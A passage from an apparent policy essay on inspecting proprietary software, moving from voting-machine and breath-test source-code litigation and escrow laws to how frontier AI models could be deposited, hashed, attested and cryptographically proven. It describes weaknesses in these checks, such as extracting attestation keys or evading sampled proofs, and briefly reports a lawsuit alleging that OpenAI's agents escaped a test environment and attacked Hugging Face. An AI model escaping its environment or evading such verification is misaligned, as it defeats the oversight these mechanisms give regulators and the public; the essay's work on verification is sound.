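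Even so, 30 days was enough to find serious problems. *Insecurities and Inaccuracies of the Sequoia AVC Advantage 9.00H DRE Voting Machine* (Appel, Ginsburg and colleagues, 2008) showed that someone could replace the vote-counting program in seven minutes by prying out one chip and pushing in another. A virus could spread between machines on the cartridges used for audio ballots. The machine could also give a voter a thank-you message without having recorded the vote. The researchers traced the odd primary totals to programming errors, which confirmed the suspicion that had gained them access.

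Sequoia rejected the conclusions and, according to Computerworld's *Study rips US e-voting machines as easily hackable*, complained that the researchers had removed security hardware before testing the machine. That objection is relevant to how easily an intruder could reach the chip, but it doesn't address the programming errors, which had affected a real election without any intruder.

### The fight over publication

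The experts had negotiated their right to publish before they saw the code, but they still had to fight for it afterwards. They delivered the report on September 2, 2008 and expected to release it on October 2. On September 24, after hearing from Sequoia's lawyer, Feinberg told them not to. In *Judge Suppresses Report on Voting Machine Security* (Princeton CITP, 2008), Appel complained that she had done so without any written motion or argument. Her decision kept the report from the governor, from state legislators who had asked to read it, and from voters who were deciding whether to request a paper absentee ballot for the presidential election.

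Feinberg allowed publication on October 17, with four paragraphs and six appendices blacked out while she considered Sequoia's claim that they revealed trade secrets. The claim failed, and two years later, in October 2010, she let Appel release the whole report (Princeton CITP, 2010).

The plaintiffs lost the case. Feinberg upheld the use of the machines in 2010, though she ordered a review of them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Electronic voting machine use upheld in N.J* (2013) reported that an appeals court agreed with her but urged more study of the state's safeguards against programming errors. The state's supreme court declined to hear the case in February 2014, according to Election Law @ Moritz's *Gusciora v. Christie*. The inspection gave the public a detailed account of the machines' faults, but the courts did not find that using the machines was unlawful.

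### Curling v. Raffensperger

A longer case in Georgia ended similarly. It began because the Coalition for Good Governance, a nonprofit, did not trust the result of a 2017 special election for Congress, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Donna Curling, et al. v. Brad Raffensperger, et al* (2022). The Coalition and several voters challenged Georgia's paperless Diebold machines. Judge Amy Totenberg barred the state from using them after 2019, and Georgia bought a new system from Dominion Voting Systems.

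Georgia's voters now make their choices on a touchscreen, the ImageCast X, which prints a paper ballot. The ballot lists the choices in small text and encodes them in a QR code. The scanners counted only the QR code, which voters can't read. The plaintiffs revised their case to challenge this system, and in September 2020 Totenberg let their experts test it.

J. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, carried out the inspection with Drew Springall of Auburn University. Halderman (2023) recounts that they received a touchscreen and a ballot scanner, both set up as they would be for a real Georgia election, and the access cards and passwords that poll workers use. They did not get the source code. A protective order required them to maintain secrecy, and cameras recorded them continuously. They spent about twelve person-weeks looking for ways to break in.

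The most serious flaw the researchers found was in how the touchscreens unpacked the files that define the ballot. County workers prepare these files on a central computer and carry them to the machines on USB sticks. An attacker who altered one of the files could install their own program on every touchscreen in the county. That program could change the QR code without changing the printed text, so a voter would see nothing wrong. The researchers could also forge technicians' smart cards and rewrite a machine's logs. They knew of no evidence that anyone had used these flaws to change votes.

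Halderman filed the 96-page report under seal on July 1, 2021. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that Totenberg kept it secret out of concern that hackers could use it during an election. The secrecy also kept the report from people who might have fixed the problems. Dominion couldn't see it until the court directed the parties to share it in December 2021. Two months later, Totenberg let the researchers send it to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect election systems. CISA confirmed the findings and published an advisory in June 2022 that listed nine vulnerabilities but gave few details.

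Dominion meanwhile commissioned a rebuttal from MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, which it retained through its lawyers, according to MITRE's *Independent Technical Review* (2022). MITRE judged the attacks impractical, but Halderman points out that it had no access to the equipment and assumed that officials strictly controlled who could touch the machines. In Coffee County, Georgia, insiders had already let in outsiders after the 2020 election, and the outsiders had copied the software and distributed it. The plaintiffs' lawsuit first revealed this breach. MITRE's argument might hold in a county that controls access strictly, but at least one of Georgia's 159 counties had failed to do so.

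By 2023 almost everyone involved wanted the report published, including the plaintiffs, Dominion, CISA and Georgia's Secretary of State, Brad Raffensperger. In Freedom to Tinker's *Statement by Computer Security Experts, May 12, 2023* (2023), outside specialists argued that keeping flaws secret after the vendor has had time to repair them harms the people who rely on the software. Totenberg released the report that June with a few narrow redactions that the researchers had proposed. MITRE's review came out too, and Raffensperger cited it in his office's *Raffensperger Update to MITRE Report* (2023) as proof that the state's elections were secure. By then Dominion had produced new software, which the EAC certified in March 2023, but Georgia decided not to install it until after the 2024 presidential election. Halderman had no access to the new version and couldn't say whether it worked.

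Totenberg held a 17-day trial in January 2024, at which Halderman showed how to restart a touchscreen in a vulnerable mode by poking a ballpoint pen into the back. On March 31, 2025, Totenberg dismissed the case because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the claim. In its *Opinion and Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia explained that the voters claimed they couldn't check the QR codes, and no higher court had recognised this as a legal injury. They had not claimed that the codes would stop anyone from voting or make the count wrong.

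Raffensperger called the dismissal a "resounding vindication" of Georgia's elections, according to the Georgia Secretary of State (2025). But Totenberg expressly made no findings about whether the machines were secure, because the court lacked jurisdiction to decide that. She wrote that the plaintiffs had identified substantial concerns and that their work had prompted new legislation. Under a 2024 law, the printed text, rather than the QR code, would become the official vote on July 1, 2026. The court also refused the plaintiffs' request for nearly $6 million in legal fees, according to Clark Hill (2025), the state's law firm.

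### When a statute already grants access

Elsewhere, people have gone to court to enforce a right that legislators had already given them. Wisconsin lets each party to a recount name people to inspect the software that counted the votes, if they agree to keep proprietary information confidential. Jill Stein, the Green Party's presidential candidate, requested a recount there in 2016 and invoked this right. ES&S and Dominion did not dispute her experts' right to inspect the software, but they went to court to have the confidentiality agreement bar the experts from stating their conclusions in public. A county judge ruled against the companies, and the state's Court of Appeals agreed, so the experts could publicly state their conclusions about the software as long as they kept the code secret.

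In the Philippines, a 2007 election law requires the Commission on Elections to open the source code of its chosen voting technology promptly to any interested party or group for review. The Center for People Empowerment in Governance (CenPEG), a policy group, asked for the code before the country's first nationwide automated election in May 2010 and didn't get it. CenPEG petitioned the Supreme Court, which ordered the commission in September 2010, after the election, to make the code available immediately to CenPEG and other interested groups. A dispute between the companies that supplied and owned the software kept reviewers from seeing the code until May 2013, days before the next national vote.

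Unlike Jennings, CenPEG didn't have to prove that it suspected a particular bug, because the law gave it a right to review the code. But it still depended on the commission to obtain the code from a private owner. New York's advance waiver is meant to prevent this sort of difficulty.

### Software that accuses a defendant

Criminal defendants have a stronger claim to see proprietary source code than voters do, because the state is using the software's output to convict them. New Jersey's courts have considered such claims from defendants twice.

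In *State v. Chun*, people charged with drunk driving challenged the Alcotest, a breath-testing machine made by the German company Dräger. The state's Supreme Court had independent firms examine the source code, one for the defendants and one for the manufacturer. They found, among other things, an error that could produce a wrong result when the police took a third breath sample. In March 2008, three months before Feinberg signed her protective order for Sequoia's code, the court ruled that the machine was reliable enough to use. It required corrections and set conditions on the evidence, but did not throw out every earlier test.

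In *State v. Pickett*, a murder case, prosecutors wanted to use results from TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect. Its maker, Cybergenetics, offered to let a defence expert read the code, but only on the company's computer, taking notes only by hand, and with a $1 million penalty for mishandling the code. The defence estimated that reading the program's roughly 170,000 lines under those conditions would take eight and a half years.

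A New Jersey appeals court ordered much better access in 2021. It considered whether the request had a rational basis, how specific it was and whether a protective order could safeguard Cybergenetics' property. It ruled that the defence was entitled to the source code and to the records of how the company had designed and tested the program, including bug reports. Unlike Gary in Florida, the court did not expect the defendant to identify a fault first. It reasoned that he needed the code to test whether the program was reliable enough for a jury to hear its results.

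In criminal cases, judges can also exclude the evidence if the owner won't disclose the code, and the trial can go on without it. Election courts usually lack this remedy because they can't easily exclude a whole county's votes. The same reasoning would help a defendant if prosecutors relied on a frontier model to identify a voice or summarise thousands of messages. But the defence would learn much less from such a model's source code than it did from the Alcotest's, so a useful order would have to let experts run the model on test cases.

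### Copyright suits against OpenAI

Copyright owners have already used discovery to examine internal material at OpenAI, a frontier developer. Their claim depends on whether OpenAI copied their work to train its models, so the training data is plainly relevant. OpenAI treats that data as a trade secret.

In 2024, OpenAI and the authors suing it in San Francisco agreed on a procedure for inspecting training data that closely resembles the one for source code. OpenAI put the data on a secured computer with no internet connection, in a room at its own office. The authors' representatives had to sign a confidentiality agreement and leave recording devices outside. They could take notes but couldn't copy the data.

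In the lawsuit that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI in New York, OpenAI provided two virtual machines (isolated computers simulated in software) for the publishers' experts to search. Experts who work on the owner's equipment risk losing their work. In a November 2024 letter to the court, the publishers' lawyers reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased search results and programs from one of the machines, after the publishers had put in more than 150 hours of work. The lawyers did not allege that the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a system change that the publishers had requested.

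The publishers also needed to read ChatGPT's conversations with users to learn how often it reproduced their articles. OpenAI objected that nearly all of these conversations were irrelevant and that handing them over would invade people's privacy. A magistrate judge ordered the company in November 2025 to produce a sample of 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The judges thought the sampling, the removal of identifying details and the existing protective order reduced the harm to privacy enough to justify disclosure.

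These cases show that courts can handle inspection on the scale of a modern AI company, but not that a court would let anyone investigate a model's safety. A judge allows the inspection needed to decide the claim, and a newspaper looking for its own articles doesn't need to find out whether the model can help someone build a weapon. Protective orders also usually restrict use of the material to the case, so an expert who found a dangerous flaw would probably have to ask the judge before reporting it, as Halderman's side did before he could tell CISA.

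### The FTC's demands and California's suit

Two proceedings that began in 2026 concern safety itself. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, was investigating whether Anthropic and OpenAI had broken consumer law. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026).

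The FTC can demand documents, written answers and testimony during an investigation without first suing anyone, and it goes to a judge only if the company refuses. It could therefore compare what a developer knew about a risk with what the company told customers, which is central to a deception case. That comparison doesn't require anyone to test a model, and the reported demands are for documents and testimony. The FTC must keep trade secrets confidential, so outside evaluators may learn little unless the agency brings a case or publishes a settlement.

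California's suit against OpenAI could lead to a closer inspection. The state sued on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). To prove this, the state will need to know how OpenAI set up the test environment, what its agents did there and whether staff had warned of an escape. Logs, configuration files and internal messages are clearly relevant, and OpenAI would struggle to withhold them entirely if the judge offered a protective order.

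Access to the model would be harder to get. OpenAI could argue that the logs already record what the agents did, so the state doesn't need access to the weights. California could answer that its experts must run the model again, under different safeguards, to find out whether the company should have expected the attack. A court could give them access to the main model, which the outside researchers at OpenAI's offices didn't get. Feinberg's order suggests how this might work. The state's experts could run the model for a fixed period on isolated computers, bring in their own tools and leave without a copy of the weights.

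OpenAI may also rely on the trade-secret privilege. California's evidence code contains almost the same privilege as Florida's, including the exception for fraud and injustice. Jennings's experience is a reason for the state to base its case for access on events it can document rather than on a possible hidden fault.

### Who can sue, and when

A federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete and personal injury or soon will, the defendant caused it, and the court can remedy it. Totenberg's order in *Curling* quotes the Supreme Court's view that this rule screens out people with only a "general legal, moral, ideological, or policy objection" to what the government does. The Coalition for Good Governance lost under this rule again in January 2026, when an appeals court rejected its challenge to a different set of Georgia election laws, as Bloomberg Law's *Georgia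 Election Law Challenge Rejected on Appeal Over Standing* (2026) reported.

An evaluator who merely suspects that a closed model is dangerous has a similar problem, because being unable to check a model is even further from a recognised injury than being unable to check one's own ballot. Hugging Face could sue over the attack on its systems, and a newspaper can sue over its articles. State attorneys general can enforce their states' laws without having been hacked themselves. An evaluator's most realistic way into court is probably as an expert for a party that can sue, which is how Appel and Halderman got access.

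Legislators can give more people the right to sue. Florida's election law allows any candidate, voter or taxpayer to contest a result, and the Philippine law gave CenPEG a right it could enforce. State courts are also not bound by the federal rule on standing, which may explain why New Jersey's voters got a judgment on the merits and Georgia's didn't. If Congress or a state gave qualified evaluators a right of access to frontier models, a developer's refusal could itself count as the injury needed for standing.

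Without such a law, litigation tends to come after the harm. A court can in principle stop an injury that is about to happen, but the plaintiff needs evidence that it is likely, and the best evidence is often inside the software. Even plaintiffs who get past this can wait years. New Jersey's plaintiffs saw the code almost four years after filing their suit, and Georgia's waited three years for a machine. The voting machines were still in use when the experts arrived, but a developer may replace an AI model several times in that period.

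For this reason, anyone suing over a model's behaviour should immediately ask the court to make the developer preserve the version involved, along with its system instructions, filters and logs. A judge in the copyright litigation made a similar order in May 2025, requiring OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The judge can decide later who may examine the material, but only if the developer still has it.

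## Depositing the software and proving that it is the version in use

A court can preserve software only from the day someone asks it to. Escrow laws require a copy to be deposited earlier, usually around the time the state approves a system, so that an investigator can later find out what the program contained when people used it to vote. The copy has to be complete and match the program on the machines. Legislators have generally paid more attention to whether the copy is complete than to whether it matches.

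### What California's vendors deposit

The California Elections Code requires a deposit within ten business days after the Secretary of State certifies a new or updated voting system. The vendor or county that sought approval has to arrange it, but the copy must come directly from the agency that tested the system. This makes it hard for a vendor to show the testers one version and deposit another. But vendors can deposit the code themselves for the separate systems that only military and overseas voters use to mark ballots.

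The deposit must contain an exact copy of the approved source code for every component, with build instructions that let a neutral third party produce executable code identical to the code installed on the certified machines. This standard is demanding because compilers often write the date or a folder name into their output, so compiling the same source twice can produce slightly different programs. The build instructions have to control for this.

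The California Secretary of State's regulations require the storage facility to be in California, with a temperature between 60 and 72 degrees Fahrenheit and humidity between 35 and 45 percent. The vendor must certify to each affected county that the deposit is complete, and a county that later wants to buy the system must receive a copy of that certificate before it signs a contract. Once the software has been used in an election, nobody may alter the deposit. Any change to a voting system requires a new deposit before the next election, and the old version must stay in storage at least as long as the law requires for other records of the election in which it was used.

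If a court orders the escrow opened, its order must name each person who may review the material and whoever is responsible for preventing tampering. A county can demand access under its escrow agreement, but the escrow company must refuse if the vendor sends it a sworn statement that the conditions for access haven't been met.

The regulations also expressly excuse the escrow company from checking what it receives. A disc with the wrong version, or without a file needed to build the program, could be stored correctly for years before anyone noticed. The Secretary of State may audit a deposit, but only for cause. The direct transfer from the testing agency probably does more to prevent such mistakes than anything the escrow company does.

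### Custody in Illinois and Michigan

Under the Illinois Compiled Statutes' *Production of ballot counting code and attendance of witnesses*, vendors deposit their code with the State Board of Elections, rather than an escrow company, when they apply for approval. The board must keep the code confidential, and the state's freedom-of-information law doesn't apply to it. But if someone contests an election, each party may name people to receive the code after signing a confidentiality agreement. A losing candidate who contests an election in Illinois therefore starts with the access that Christine Jennings spent months seeking in Florida.

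The Illinois board must also verify the code, including that it matches the instructions actually used to count ballots. It must provide qualified people with no ties to any vendor to do this. Because the board holds the code itself, it doesn't need anyone's permission to start. But the board also approved the system, so a candidate who accuses it of a mistake has to trust the copy it keeps as evidence.

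The Michigan Election Law's *Computer program; disposition and use of source code* requires a vendor to place its source code and any later revisions in an escrow account. The Secretary of State, or an agent, may use the code only to analyse and test the software, and can't disclose proprietary information to any other person or agency without the vendor's written consent. State testers may therefore be unable to explain a flaw to a county if the explanation would reveal the code. The section doesn't mention build instructions or require anyone to compare the deposited code with the software on the machines.

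### From the deposit to the machine

Without that comparison, a deposit proves only that the vendor submitted the software, not that it is the version in use. A vendor may send a county an urgent fix and forget to deposit it, or could deliberately deposit clean code and install something else.

The trusted build connects the source code that reviewers read to a finished program. In the federal procedure, the laboratory wipes a computer's storage and installs the operating system, compiler and other tools. It loads the reviewed source code, confirms that nobody has changed it since the review, and compiles it. The vendor's staff may advise and watch. The laboratory then makes the installation discs from the compiled program. The laboratory controls the compiler as well as the source because a tampered compiler can insert instructions that appear nowhere in the source, as Ken Thompson explained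 in a 1984 lecture.

At each stage the laboratory records hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file, often 64 characters long whatever the file's size. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, and with a good formula nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. Officials can therefore confirm that two programs are identical by comparing their hashes, without reading either program.

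To check a machine in the field, an official copies its installed files to a separate, clean computer, computes their hashes, and compares them with the certified list. SLI Compliance's *Voting Systems vs. Slot Machines* (2018) describes a protocol that automates this. A third party's program connects to the machine, identifies its software, produces the hashes and compares them with a trusted list in real time. Officials can repeat the check at any time. In Nevada, a component doesn't count as part of the official voting system until officials have thoroughly examined it, according to the Nevada Secretary of State's *Voting System Testing and Security* (2016).

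The machine being inspected should not compute its own hash, because altered software can display the value that officials expect. The list of expected hashes should come from the laboratory or the state, since a vendor that supplied both the program and the list could make any program match.

Even a careful field check covers only the files on the list. Each election needs new ballot-definition files, which can't have a certified hash because they didn't exist when the laboratory tested the system. Halderman's attack on Georgia's touchscreens used files of this kind. The check also covers only the software installed at that moment, and someone could replace it the next morning. Officials use seals and custody records to cover the time between checks. Verified Voting's *The Election Chain of Custody Blueprint*, published in September, recommends continuous logging, tasks that need more than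 one person, and independent reconciliation of the records. An audit of paper ballots can still catch a wrong result if all these measures fail.

### Unapproved software in California and a faulty check in Texas

The software installed on voting machines can differ from the version the state approved. In 2003, California officials learned that Diebold had installed software in Alameda County that the state had not certified. Kevin Shelley, then Secretary of State, ordered an audit, which found uncertified software in all 17 counties that used Diebold's equipment. In three of them, including Los Angeles, the software had not passed federal testing either. Shelley banned one of Diebold's touchscreen models the following spring, and the company later paid $2.6 million to settle a lawsuit brought by the state and Alameda County.

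An expert could have inspected exact copies of the certified versions and missed all of this. The auditors found it by asking what software was on the counties' machines. The sworn statement that North Carolina requires from a vendor's chief executive discourages such differences between certified and installed software but doesn't detect them.

The comparison itself can also go wrong. In 2020, Texas's examiners found that a script ES&S used to check hashes on its machines could report a match when a file it needed for the comparison was missing. They also learned that ES&S staff had been running the check for some counties. So the company being checked could have reported a match to a county when nothing had been compared. Officials can guard against false matches by first testing the checker on a file they have deliberately altered. If it still reports a match, the checker is unreliable.

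### Nevada's slot machines

Nevada checks gambling software more strictly than most states check voting software. *Gambling on Voting*, an old newspaper editorial reposted by LinuxSecurity, describes a visit to the state's gambling laboratory. The Nevada Gaming Control Board had copies of all gambling software then in use, and an archive going back years. Casinos couldn't legally use software that wasn't on file, and inspectors constantly spot-checked the machines. *Approval of gaming device or inter-casino linked system required* (Nevada Revised Statutes, 2020) still provides for disciplinary action against anyone who operates an unapproved device.

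The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026) defines a "control program" as source or executable code that affects the result of a wager by determining win or loss. Changing a control program counts as modifying the gaming machine, which requires approval, but manufacturers can usually change graphics and sound freely. Anyone who writes a control program must hold a licence or work as a contractor under the state's rules. If the commission finds a contractor unsuitable, it can revoke its approval of machines that contain the contractor's code.

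The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) also require a machine to verify the integrity of its own control programs and to stop play if someone removes the storage device that holds them. An altered machine might falsely pass its own check, so the board also needs inspectors with their own tools. Under the board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026), it charges manufacturers for inspections and can bill them for an independent technical expert.

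The gambling rules most useful for AI concern games that run partly on a central server, where the operator can change the software remotely. The server must be in a secure area and must log the time and date of each remote access and the programs transferred or changed. The operator must protect the server's access logs from alteration and keep them for at least 90 days. A new control program must go into a separate part of memory, and the system must authenticate it before unpacking or installing it. Each machine must also store a full history of at least the last ten games, including wagers and outcomes.

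A similar rule for a hosted AI model would require the developer to log every change to the weights, system instructions and filters, and to keep enough recent exchanges to reconstruct a disputed answer. Those exchanges would be far more private than a record of slot-machine spins. An exemption like Nevada's for graphics would also be hard to write, because even a small change, such as rewording the system instructions, can alter a model's answers as much as new weights do.

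Nevada also has an advantage because its casinos are in the state and need its licence. It requires the core servers for online gambling to be in the state too, unless the board's chair agrees otherwise. Few governments could require a frontier model's servers to be on their territory, or enter the data centre unannounced.

### What an AI deposit would contain

A sealed copy of the weights would be of little use alone. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for checking the answers of hosted models, gives a good list of what else determines an answer, including the number formats, the model's structure, the software that splits text into tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), the templates and hidden instructions added to each request, the rule for choosing the next token, and the rule for stopping. A deposit would need these and the safety filters too.

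The weights take up nearly all the space in an AI deposit. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, needs about 2 terabytes. The Sequoia voting machine that Appel's team examined had almost 130,000 lines of source code, or about 5 megabytes at 40 characters a line, and a complete modern voting system might need a few tens of megabytes. The AI deposit is therefore roughly 100,000 times larger than a complete voting system's, but it still fits on one hard disk, and its hash is no longer than that of a ballot scanner's program. Monthly deposits of new weights for two years would total only 48 terabytes.

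Running the model is harder than storing it. A widely used AI chip, Nvidia's H100, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding 2 terabytes of weights would take 25 of them, or four of the usual eight-chip servers. An investigator who only wanted to reproduce one answer could use fewer chips by loading the model in pieces, but that would be too slow for a hospital that relied on the deposit to keep a service running.

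The software that serves the model is another obstacle. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a talk transcribed by the programmer Simon Willison that the company runs its Claude models on four families of chips, and that each needs its own tailored software, which is expensive and difficult to build. An escrow agent with one kind of chip would need the right version of that software and someone who knew how to operate it.

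Even then, the model might not repeat its answer. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, notes that the results of ordinary AI arithmetic depend on the chip's low-level programs, how many requests it handles together and the order in which it adds numbers. The differences are tiny, but if one changes a single token, the rest of the answer may change too. California can require a rebuilt voting program to be identical to the installed one. Someone investigating an AI model can confirm that the weights are identical, but may have to run a request many times to estimate how often the model gives the disputed answer.

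Escrow would still be possible despite frequent changes. Under a rule like California's, each reworded instruction would need a new deposit, but the deposit would be only a few kilobytes and a developer could send it automatically. Matching the deposit to the version in use is harder, because even a deposit updated every night doesn't prove which version answered a particular customer.

The strongest objection to depositing weights is that they could be stolen. When outsiders copied Georgia's voting software from Coffee County, they could search it for flaws, but the state could respond with repairs and closer custody. Neither would help once someone had stolen a model's weights. Each escrow site would be another target for thieves, and storage rules that cover hazards such as humidity would not protect the weights from a foreign intelligence service.

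A developer could reduce the risk by encrypting the deposit and dividing the key among itself, the escrow agent and a regulator, so that any two could open it together. A thief who broke into the vault would get nothing usable, and the developer couldn't block access alone. But nobody can inspect an encrypted deposit, so someone would have to check it first. California's direct transfer is a sensible precedent for this. The evaluators could record the model's hash during their tests and confirm that the deposit copy matched it when the developer encrypted the copy.

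### Publishing a hash or a fingerprint

A developer that won't deposit its weights could publish a hash of them instead. This takes almost no effort and reveals nothing useful about the model. If a court later ordered the developer to produce the version it offered in March, anyone could check whether the files matched the hash from March. Evaluators could put the same hash in their report to identify exactly which weights they had tested.

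The hash doesn't prove that the developer will keep the weights or that it used them to answer anyone. A developer could attach a signed receipt to each answer naming the model that produced it, but, as Song observes, this requires trusting the party under suspicion. The public would have the equivalent of the certified list of hashes used in elections, but no way to check the model in use against it.

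Fingerprinting can help show that the deposited model is the one in use. With *TOPLOC*, the provider's system records small fingerprints of a model's internal calculations as it writes an answer. Another organisation can later check them with a fraction of the original computation and detect a change in the model or the prompt. The checker needs a copy of the weights and the full prompt, which an ordinary customer of a closed model never has. An escrow agent could hold both and use the fingerprints to check whether the deposited model produced the answers users received, though the deposited weights could still be stolen.

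### Hardware attestation

Attestation lets a remote customer or inspector check which software a computer has loaded. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the processor. When the computer starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads. The customer or inspector sends a random number, and the processor uses its key to sign that number together with the hash. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old reply. The customer or inspector then checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and the hash against a list of approved software.

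Apple has used this method since 2024 for its Private Cloud Compute service. It publishes the software that its servers run and records the hashes in a public log. Before every connection, an iPhone checks that the server can attest to running software in the log, and it sends no request if the server can't. This is probably the closest thing in commercial AI to a trusted build followed by a field check.

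Attestation adds little to the cost of running a model, but the inspector has to check what it covers. The hash may include the serving software but not the weights, which the computer usually loads later, so the approved software must also hash the weights and report the result. The customer also needs to encrypt each request so that only the attested machine can read it. Otherwise the operator could show the inspector an attested server while answering the customer from a cheaper one.

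Song points out that attestation moves trust to the chip manufacturer's keys and firmware, and that schemes built for particular GPUs, the processors that run most AI models, don't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, both of which Anthropic uses. Physical access is a more serious weakness. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the security firm Synkhronix showed that they could extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD server processors by attaching equipment that cost less than $1,000 to the machine's memory. An AI developer or its cloud provider owns the machines and could do this at leisure, so inspectors can't rule out such an attack as a hospital worried about remote hackers reasonably could. Inspectors could in principle attach their own monitoring devices to the chips, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the designs.

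### Cryptographic proof of which model answered

With a cryptographic proof, the checker would not have to trust either the chip or the developer. The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that binds it to one set of weights. For each answer, the developer writes the model's calculation as a very large system of equations and proves that the committed weights satisfy them. The checker tests the equations at random points, where a false calculation would almost certainly fail. In a zero-knowledge proof, the checker learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answer reveals.

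In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described the best such proofs for language models as thousands of times slower than running the model normally. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports that the start-up Attestable, which claimed to have made such proofs practical, raised $20 million in August. On November 2, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which the company built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography firm StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available Meta model with 400 billion weights.

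*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the prototype's performance. The developer needs about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 GPU can prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. In total, proving an answer took around 72 times as much GPU time as producing it, rising to 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

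This would let an evaluator confirm that the tested model is the one the public gets, which, as Pogorelec notes, evaluators otherwise can't do. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, lists a regulatory use in which officials check that a company serves only approved models. This would amount to Nevada's rule for slot machines.

FlashProve still proves much less than that. Solberg, who built the rival system Sable, says that by default a FlashProve proof checks a single token, the most likely one to follow the text so far. An optional setting checks every token in a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check the random choices that most chat services make between likely tokens, and it can't detect whether someone has cut a reply short. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than a long document contains.

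FlashProve also proves a whole-number version of the model instead of the original, because ordinary AI arithmetic uses rounded decimals, which are awkward to prove. According to Solberg, the two versions disagreed on the most likely next token in 6.8 percent of positions in one collection of text and 9.4 percent in another. If a developer served the original model but proved the whole-number version, roughly that share of the tokens it had honestly generated would fail the check. The developer could avoid this by serving the whole-number version to everyone, but its customers would then be using a slightly different model.

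An auditor could demand proofs for only a sample of replies. Proving one reply in a thousand, at 72 times the normal cost, would add about 7 percent to a developer's GPU bill. Suppose a developer secretly sent 1 percent of its requests to a cheaper model, and an auditor demanded proofs for 500 replies chosen at random afterwards. If every proof reliably exposed a substitution, the auditor would have a better than 99 percent chance of catching at least one. But a cheaper model often picks the same next token as a better one, so checking a single token can miss a substitution. If the two models agreed 70 percent of the time, 500 one-token checks would have only about a 78 percent chance of catching the developer. To improve those odds, the auditor would have to demand more proofs or check more of each reply.

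Sable covers more of the answer, proving every token the model generated, along with the random choices and the point where the reply stopped, for up to 16,384 tokens. Solberg reports that proving 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost about 6.4 cents, with a proof of roughly 135 megabytes. But Sable also uses a whole-number stand-in, and its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. They would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so the system suits openly available models or an auditor who needs only a limited number of proofs.

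Another approach is to prove a random sample of the calculations, as *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposed in March. Song uses sampling to check the model in its normal arithmetic, with its hidden instructions included in the commitment. This requires a generous tolerance, and at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. The proofs are also far from frontier scale. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took about 450 seconds of GPU time.

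Proof systems have a version of the trusted-build problem. Anthropic's team used the proof assistant Lean to prove FlashProve's protocol correct, and wrote a slow reference checker in Lean and a fast one in C++. The two checkers gave the same result on every test proof. But according to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so someone still has to compare them.

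Even if these methods worked perfectly, they would show only that an answer came from the committed weights, not that the model is safe. In the same way, a matching hash shows only that a county installed the certified program, which may still contain bugs.

### Promises to keep old models

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve, for at least as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it had publicly released. That would help a court that wanted to examine a retired model, particularly if Anthropic had published a hash of the weights while the model was in use. But the promise doesn't cover the instructions and software around the weights, and it doesn't entitle a hospital to run the model after Anthropic withdraws it. The promise would also end if Anthropic failed, which is when the hospital would most need it.

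Developers and policymakers have shown little interest in depositing weights with a third party. A more developed idea is to leave the weights with the developer and collect evidence about them. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in their memory during training. The developer would keep the full training records, and an inspector could later have the developer reproduce parts of the training to show that the records matched the fingerprints. The proposal is meant to enforce limits on large training runs, but the records would also help establish where a deployed model came from.

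For most disputes, leaving the weights with the developer is probably better. A published hash, a legal duty to preserve each version and logs like Nevada's would give an investigator most of what escrow offers, without creating another copy to steal. The developer could still illegally destroy the files, but the hash would at least stop it from passing off a different model as the original.

The best argument for depositing the weights themselves is that a government agency that depends on a model could keep using it if the developer stopped supporting it, which a hash alone wouldn't allow. The agency could ask for an encrypted deposit that opens in that event, along with the serving software and a licence to use both. The licence would have to be in place before the developer got into financial trouble. American bankruptcy law lets customers keep certain rights to software they have already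 licensed, including rights under an escrow agreement, but it wouldn't give a new licence to a customer who had only paid for remote access to the model.

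## Deciding what reviewers need to see

A matching hash confirms that investigators have the right program, but reviewers of voting systems also need equipment and documents. Evaluators and developers still disagree about what reviewers of AI models need.

### What voting-system reviewers use

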